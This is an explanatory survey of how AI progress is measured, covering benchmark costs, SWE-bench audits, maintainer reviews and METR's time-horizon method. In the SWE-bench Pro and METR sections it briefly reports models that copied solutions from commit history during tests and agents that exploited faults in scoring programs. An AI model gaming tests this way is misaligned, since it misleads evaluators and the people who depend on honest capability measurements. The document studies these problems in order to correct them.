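| AIME (practice exams for 2024 and 2025) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, so those data are compatible with no fall. The other two falls are large but well below the top of Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI's use of per-token prices. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question because it generates more tokens.

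They also estimated how much of the decline came from better algorithms. Anyone can run a model with openly published parameters, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year for these models. Dividing that by the yearly hardware improvement of about 1.4-fold leaves roughly 3-fold a year for algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The newest models can therefore become more expensive to use even as the price of matching last year's models falls. Suppose last year's record score cost $100. If the price of a given score falls fivefold a year, that score now costs $20. If record-setting runs become three times as expensive, this year's record costs $300.

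Gundlach and colleagues compared the growth of scores with and without a control for cost to see how much progress was associated with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer grew 3.7-fold a year without the control and 2.0-fold with it, so about half of the progress on the logit scale was associated with higher spending. On AIME, the share was about 15%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores without directly raising the cost of answers.

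The figure of one half is uncertain because it depends heavily on the choice of sample. It comes from all 53 data points on the Pareto frontier, which include cheap models as well as record holders. Among the seven models that held the GPQA Diamond record, controlling for cost made no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few to show that spending was irrelevant. The method also measures only association, and newer and more expensive models may differ in training and size as well as in the length of their answers.

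### Diminishing returns on long tasks

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' scores rose only modestly with extra time, even though agents can use extra compute to test and revise their work, which might be expected to keep scores growing for longer. The study covered ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench, which both record the best verified solution so far at several points during a run. When the time allowed grew to between 2.5 and 3 times its starting value, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100. By the formula for odds and compute, each doubling of the time multiplied the odds by only about 1.2.

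The models gained unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Only the best solution counts, so a recorded score can't fall, and a few improving models are enough to raise the average. Zheng and colleagues found that 83% of models improved on a typical task in the first interval they measured, but only 48% did in the last. They also tested a rule that stops a run when the expected gain no longer justifies continuing. In a replay of past runs, the rule cut running time by about a third and lowered scores by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench.

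On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores but ended up far apart as the runs continued. A test with a short time limit would have given them similar scores.

### Time horizons without chain of thought

Another way to handle the budget is to remove the chain of thought. The Think Fast test suite, from 2026, estimates the time horizon of models that must answer immediately. It expresses the difficulty of each question as the time a person needs to answer it. In 31 of its 37 benchmarks, the answer is a single token. On these short-answer benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour.

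GPT-6 Astra did much better, but the suite was too easy to give it a reliable time horizon. Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The time horizon is the point where a fitted S-curve crosses 50%, and with so few long tasks that Astra failed, the curve hardly fell. The researchers who ran the test tried several ways around this:

| Treatment of the short-answer benchmarks | Astra's estimated time horizon |
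|---|---|
| All 31 as they stand | 2.5 hours (95% interval from 13 minutes with no upper limit) |
| Ten imaginary benchmarks added, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and a score of 0% | 19 minutes (8 minutes to 1 hour) |
| Benchmarks that Astra saturates left out | 9 minutes |

Their best guess is a rough 15 to 40 minutes, and they say a better estimate will need longer tasks. The result depends largely on the imaginary benchmarks, and rises to over an hour with only one of them instead of ten. A reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score 0% on tasks of two hours or more, and that the data show little more than that the figure is above 8 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks has the opposite problem, because it removes the tasks Astra did best on.

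Astra's ability without chain of thought also varies too much for one number to describe it well. Among the benchmarks that gave usable estimates, its time horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on detecting sabotage from an agent's actions.

The raw scores are more informative than the time horizon. Without chain of thought, accuracy rose from 64% with GPT-5.5 to 89% with Astra on GPQA Diamond, and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics. In 2024, o1 needed its maximum test-time compute to reach 77.3% on GPQA Diamond. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, so its gains can't come only from longer thinking.

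The test doesn't remove every benefit of extra computation, though. When the researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to each prompt, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The model does computation on every token it reads, and it apparently used some of that computation to solve the problems. Training on long chains of thought may also have improved its immediate answers, in which case part of the gain without chain of thought would still come from longer thinking during training.

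Progress since 2024 has therefore not come only from longer thinking, although longer thinking contributed a great deal on some tests. On Epoch AI's index, scores also kept rising among models without reasoning training, but less than half as fast as at the overall frontier. Chain of thought probably remains most valuable for problems with many dependent steps. Without it, Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku problems and 15% of the KenKen puzzles.

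## SWE-bench and the measurement of coding agents

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests whether a model can repair real software. When it appeared in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of its tasks. Developers soon began routinely reporting their scores when they announced new models. By early 2026 the record on the benchmark's main version was 81%, and OpenAI, which had produced that version, was advising other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

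### What a task consists of

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can report a bug or request a feature by writing an "issue". Someone may then submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that the maintainers merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it.

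The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the login code queries the database even when the user has given no username. The human repair added a two-line check.

The model has no access to the tests. A program applies the model's patch, then runs the tests that the patch should make pass and others (a median of 51) that check whether the rest of the project still works. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The human repairs change an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, so much of the work is finding the right place in the code.

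### Scores from 2023 to 2025

Claude 2 had the best result in the original paper, solving 1.96% of the tasks, while GPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. Many attempts failed before the tests could run. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches matched the existing code well enough to be applied.

Some of the tasks were also unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to fix this in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and looked for vague issues, tests that only one particular solution could pass, and tests that could fail because of the computer's setup. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and released them that August as SWE-bench Verified.

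| Date | Task set | Model | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Verified, 500 tasks | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| Early 2025 | Verified | leading models | 40–52% |
| August 2025 | Verified | record | 74.9% |
| End of 2025 | Verified | record | 80.9% |

The jump between the first two rows is a poor measure of how much models improved in ten months. By the time of the second result, OpenAI had removed many unfair tasks, and testers had better software for connecting a model to the code.

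### The model's share and the harness's share

The original experiments already give an idea of how much that software matters. Most of the projects were far too large for Claude 2's context window, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to choose which files to show it. They then varied what the model received:

| Code given to Claude 2 | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Search results, up to 50,000 tokens | 1.22% |
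| Search results, up to 13,000 tokens | 1.96% |
| The files that the human repair changed | 4.8% |
| Only the parts of those files near the changed lines | 5.93% |

The same model's score varied almost fivefold. The last two settings reveal part of the answer, so no real harness could match them, but they suggest how much Claude 2 lost by looking at the wrong code. It also solved fewer tasks when given more search results, even though the 50,000-token inputs contained an average of 51% of the files that needed changing, compared with 30% for the 13,000-token inputs. Accuracy also fell with longer inputs in the long-context tests of the same period.

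Later agents did their own searching, so a rising score could reflect a better model, a better harness or both. To isolate the model's contribution, testers can run several models in the same harness. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses runs that Epoch AI carried out this way on 95 of the Verified tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, solved 30 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, solved 63. The odds of success rose more than fourfold in about 15 months, and a better harness can't explain the gain.

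ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of interactive games, provides the opposite comparison, with one model in two harnesses. The default in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter is the harness with compaction and preserved reasoning. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores on both on the same day in September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds results for different amounts of reasoning:

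| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | – | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | maximum | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% |

With its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness than it did with maximum reasoning in the first. On tasks it solved in both, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast in the second harness.

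Many news articles, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. Going from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 55 points of the 92-point difference, and changing Astra's harness accounts for the other 37.

However, this division isn't unique. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported the effect of letting Sol keep its reasoning and use compaction. If those settings had tripled the 7.8% score, Sol would have reached about 23%. The harness would then have been worth about 16 points to Sol and 37 to Astra, so its contribution depends on the model and can't be removed by subtracting a fixed number of points.

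The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter result better reflects what a customer can get from Astra. The adapter's two features are general ways of managing a long history and give the model no information about the games.

### The February 2026 audit

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by the end of 2025, and the record had risen only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI examined 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

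They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that a programmer could not have known. For example, one task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the issue didn't mention. One such task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. Its tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

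The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the record of 80.9%. The median forecast for the end of 2025, 88%, would have been unreachable.

A lower ceiling also changes the apparent rate of progress. With a ceiling d, the quantity that corresponds to the odds is

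p / (d − p)

where p is the score. This is how much that quantity grew under each assumption:

| Period | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 83.6% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025, average per half-year | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| The following half-year | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |

With the lower ceiling, the slowdown almost disappears. The last figure depends heavily on the exact ceiling because the scores are so close to it. If models could pass ten of the 82 flawed tasks anyway, the figure would fall to about 2.5-fold. Still, the slower rise of the record score in late 2025 is weak evidence that coding ability was improving more slowly.

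### Signs of training exposure

Flawed tests keep scores down, but contamination can raise them. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

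OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they could recall. For some tasks, each model reproduced details it should not have had. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the exact fix and parts of the issue.

OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. The examples show that exposure happened, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much it added to each model's score. The 31 suspicious solutions account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the record rose in the second half of 2025. Some of them may be legitimate, since a programmer who knew Django well might also remember `edit_only`. But exposure may have helped with other tasks that nobody considered suspicious.

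OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for retiring the benchmark because, as METR notes, Anthropic's models had held the record for most of its history. But the flawed tests are public, so others can check them, and OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised answers.

The audit therefore makes the last few points of the record almost meaningless as a measure of ability, but it casts much less doubt on the earlier trend. Solving 63 tasks instead of 30 in the same harness is a gain of 35 percentage points. Flawed tests can't have produced that gain, because they make correct solutions fail. Exposure could have contributed, but its effect would have to be several times the 6.2 points to explain most of the gain.

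Jimenez and colleagues designed SWE-bench with a defence against contamination. New issues constantly appear on GitHub, so testers can keep adding tasks newer than a model's training data. In 2023, Claude 2 scored only slightly lower on issues from that year (4.23%) than on older ones (4.87%). SWE-bench Verified lacks this protection because it uses a fixed list of 500 tasks. This made scores from different years comparable, but it also gave the answers time to enter developers' training data.

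### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark by the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Verified covers only Python. The best pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

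OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken.

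If models had failed every broken task, the best score could not have been much above 70%. The best model reached 80.3% partly because some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. About 23% to 25% of the benchmark is broken in other ways. If models had failed all of those tasks, the highest possible score would be near 76%, so the best model must have passed at least a few tasks that the reviewers considered unfair.

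The model may have worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have copied the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code. A model that does this looks up the answer during the test rather than recalling one it memorised in training.

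A separate audit gives some support to OpenAI's estimate. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written, in some cases because the tests require a class name the model cannot determine. The top of that range is close to the share OpenAI found broken for reasons other than lax tests. The audit covered the whole set, whereas OpenAI looked closely only at the tasks its filter had flagged.

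By November 2026 developers were quoting scores from newer coding tests, and not always the same ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares those two models on FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the company Cognition. None of these scores can be added to the series of SWE-bench scores that began with Claude 2's 1.96%, because the tasks are different and the older models haven't been run on the new tests.

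### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Both of OpenAI's audits looked mainly for correct code that failed the tests. METR investigated the reverse problem, code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and gave them 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

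METR also gave the reviewers 47 of the original human patches. Maintainers had merged all of these, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. Standards differ between reviewers and change over time, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this.

Across the five models, 56% of solutions passed the tests, but only about 21% also satisfied the maintainers. Dividing by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewers raises the second figure to a little over 30%. METR puts the average gap after this adjustment at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would therefore not have been merged.

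Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the original problem, even though they passed every test. OpenAI could not have found these scoring errors in its February audit, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble passing.

The maintainers' decisions also provide some evidence about contamination. They accepted a little over a third of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. If the models had mostly reproduced the human repairs from memory, the two rates should have been much closer. Most of the passing AI patches were therefore probably not memorized, though a partly memorized repair could also pass the tests and still be rejected.

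One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's February audit, which found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. METR showed maintainers failed patches for 27 issues, and they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The results probably differ because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where a bad test is a likely cause. A random failure by a weaker model is more likely to be a real mistake.

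METR's data can't settle whether the benchmark exaggerated the speed of progress as well as its level. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had held the record, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it had the opposite sign.

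In at least one case the benchmark scores understated progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but according to the maintainers, the newer model mostly improved the quality of the code, which the tests don't measure.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. But METR made the review more lenient in one way, by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

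### Partial credit and complete success

The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The human patches averaged about 90% on this scale, although the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The average is higher because it gives partial credit for patches the maintainers rejected.

The gap can be much wider on long tasks. In the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, an agent operates a computer to do office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. The meaning of these scores depends on whether an agent gets partial credit for a task.

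Suppose that each task has m steps, that an agent completes each step with probability q, and that success on one step doesn't affect the others. Its average partial-credit score is q, but the share of tasks it completes without a mistake is

qᵐ

If the two OSWorld scores were averages of partial credit, the agents would complete these shares of the tasks:

| Model | Partial credit | All steps correct, 5 steps | All steps correct, 10 steps |
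|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 12% | 1.5% |

Real agents would probably do better than this, because an agent that understands a task tends to get many of its steps right together. The example still shows why a partial-credit score from one year and a complete-success score from another can't be plotted on the same trend line. The scoring method also affects comparisons between models. Astra leads Sol by 7 points with partial credit, but completes more than twice as many tasks at ten steps.

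SWE-bench counts a task as failed if any of its tests fails, so a model that fixes nine tenths of the bugs in a difficult task gets no more credit than one that writes nothing. Models can therefore improve gradually without scoring higher until they are good enough to finish the tasks, after which scores may rise quickly.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Another way to judge agents is to give them an organisation's real work and have the people who normally do it assess the results. Epoch AI tried this in *How close is AI to taking my job*, using three tasks that its staff had already done, most of them the author's own. The article argues that such subjective assessments should be used more because benchmarks keep running into the same problems. It acknowledges that safety researchers already use personal judgment when they rate how dangerous a model is.

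Epoch AI applied the same idea on a larger scale in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's work, and none met its standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

That standard is demanding, and research work at one organisation is a narrow sample of jobs. The result is still hard to reconcile with taking the coding scores literally, since Fable 5.2 had reached 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 that same month. An employee has to understand what colleagues want and produce something they can use, while a coding benchmark supplies a written description and checks the answer automatically. A pass mark that no model reaches also has the same weakness as a saturated benchmark, because six models of different ability all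 get the same result.

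## METR's time horizon for agents

SWE-bench tasks cover a limited range of difficulty. METR instead uses tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than a day. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's success rate drops to a set level, usually 50%.

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how METR's chart of time horizons became an obsession among investors as well as AI researchers.

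### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sources:

- HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.
- The team wrote another 66 single-step tasks, which take between 1 and 30 seconds.

One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script from names such as "run.sh" and "run.txt". A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

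METR then paid software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. METR converted every result to a pass or a fail. For the RE-Bench problems, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Some tasks are close variants, so METR gave each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine variants counts as much as three separate tasks.

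Finally, the team fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. Written out, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. For a success rate of 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, so the 80% time horizon is

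t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

GPT-5's results work as an example. METR's original version of the measure gave it a time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The steepness is therefore β = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81, and the formula gives these success rates:

| Length of task | GPT-5's expected success rate |
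|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts only work that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

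METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that task length is a useful measure of difficulty partly because agents often fail at stringing many actions together, more than at single steps. If an agent made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% time horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% one (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. The wider gap makes sense if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, because an agent then fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

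The gap also differs between models, which can change their ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% time horizon of 289 minutes in the original version, compared with 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But at 80%, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* lists 27 minutes for Opus and 32 for Codex-Max. By the formula, the two curves cross at about 50 minutes, so Codex-Max was more reliable on tasks shorter than that and Opus on longer ones.

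### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same scale

METR could combine three sets of tasks because it measured them all by how long they take humans, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The shortest HCAST tasks take one minute, so the time horizons of the earliest models, including GPT-2's 2 seconds, depend almost entirely on the 66 short tasks.

This is thin evidence for four years of progress. The only models before 2023 are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR had to use later substitutes for two of them. Unlike the S-curve for multiple-choice exams, the logistic curve has no guessing floor, even though a program that picked a file at random would solve the shell-script task 25% of the time. Success rates also jump at the boundary between the short tasks and HCAST.

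Even fairly large errors at this end have little effect on the long-run trend, however. The time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 and o3, whose horizon was about 110 minutes, or once every 193 days. If GPT-2's true time horizon were one second, the doubling time would be 177 days, and if it were four seconds, 211 days. Kwa and colleagues also left out the short tasks and fitted a line only to models from 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 20% faster than in the full data, and extending the line backwards roughly reproduced the earlier values.

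### The seven-month doubling and the 2026 revisions

In the original paper, the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and the 80% time horizon every 204 days. The researchers read some of the failed runs to see what had improved. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks it still failed were harder.

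In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. The removed and changed tasks mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that allowed a model to cheat. METR also replaced its testing software. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original version, including these:

| Model | Original version, minutes | January 2026 version, minutes | 95% interval, January version |
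|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress looked faster although the models hadn't changed. The effect depends on the starting date:

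| Start of the fit | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since rerunning them would have required major changes to the harness. The two versions' 95% intervals for the fits since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days). METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the revised suite measures a slightly different trend. The new testing software explains only a small part of the change.

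Comparing models across versions can therefore give a badly wrong growth rate. From the November 2023 release of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 34-fold in the original version and 89-fold in the revised one. Combining GPT-4's original value with Opus 4.5's revised value gives 38-fold growth.

METR corrected the values again in March 2026 because it had made a mistake with regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. METR also notes that results become more sensitive to modelling choices as models complete more of the tasks. The January doubling times predate this correction, and applying it would make growth look slightly slower.

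### The original trend and Claude Opus 4.6

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025 with a time horizon of 60 minutes in the January table. If the time horizon had kept doubling every 207 days, then 346 days later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, it would have reached

60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 190 minutes

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, almost four times as long as the original trend predicted. That trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the prediction. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

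This comparison uses numbers from three versions. The 207 days come from the original tasks, the 60 minutes from the January table, and the 12 hours from after the March correction. The correction can't explain the gap, because it lowered the time horizons of recent models the most. The new tasks might explain some of it, so a safer check compares models within one version. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its time horizon was about twice what the original trend predicted in both the January and original versions. In the January version, the trend predicted 150 minutes and METR measured 320. In the original version, the prediction was 140 minutes and the result was 289.

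The faster rates in the January revision gave closer predictions. From the same starting point of 60 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days implies 6.2 hours for Opus 4.6, and one of 89 days implies 14.8 hours. The measured value lies between them, but its wide interval includes both. Epoch AI has tested whether a line with a bend fits the series better than a straight one.

Progress was soon faster than forecasts based on the older rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction that the record time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. The long-run trend alone implied slightly under 20 hours. Only a month after the forecast, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours.

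Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach 167 hours by about April 2028 even at the original doubling time of 207 days, and by mid-2027 at a doubling time of 131 days. These dates assume that the trend continues and that a month-long task is comparable to the shorter ones. METR had almost no tasks for checking the second assumption.

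### Too few long tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The January revision increased the number of tasks taking at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but the added tasks weren't enough for the next generation of models.

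The upper end is so uncertain because the tasks end before the success curve falls to 50%, so the time horizon has to be extrapolated. Suppose a model's success falls slowly with task length, with β = 0.6 in the logistic formula, which is about as flat as Opus 4.5's curve in the original version. Its time horizon is 16 hours if it completes 60% of eight-hour tasks and 33 hours if it completes 70%. With 31 long tasks, completing about three more is enough to double the estimate.

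When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* had the same problem measuring that model without chain of thought.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent may get a high score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to change their scores. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored the cheating. A range that wide is of little use for a trend line, and it means that a published time horizon can depend more on this scoring choice than on what the model can do.

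The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the tasks seem too easy only because METR asks for 50% success, and that the same suite still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He also considers 50% too low a bar for work that has to be reliable. He is right about 80%, where even Mythos Preview's time horizon was only about four hours. METR replies that time horizons at much higher success rates are hard to measure. A 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That is a reasonable guess about the growth rate, but it doesn't show which tasks an agent can be trusted with today.

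### Human time as the unit

Marcus also objects to measuring difficulty by human working time. His example in *The latest AI scaling graph* is a payment-processing task with a 3,000-word specification, which took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A model and a person may find different things hard, so a task that takes a person a day could be easy for a model. Across METR's tasks, though, human time predicts the models' average success well. Its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation, according to Kwa and colleagues.

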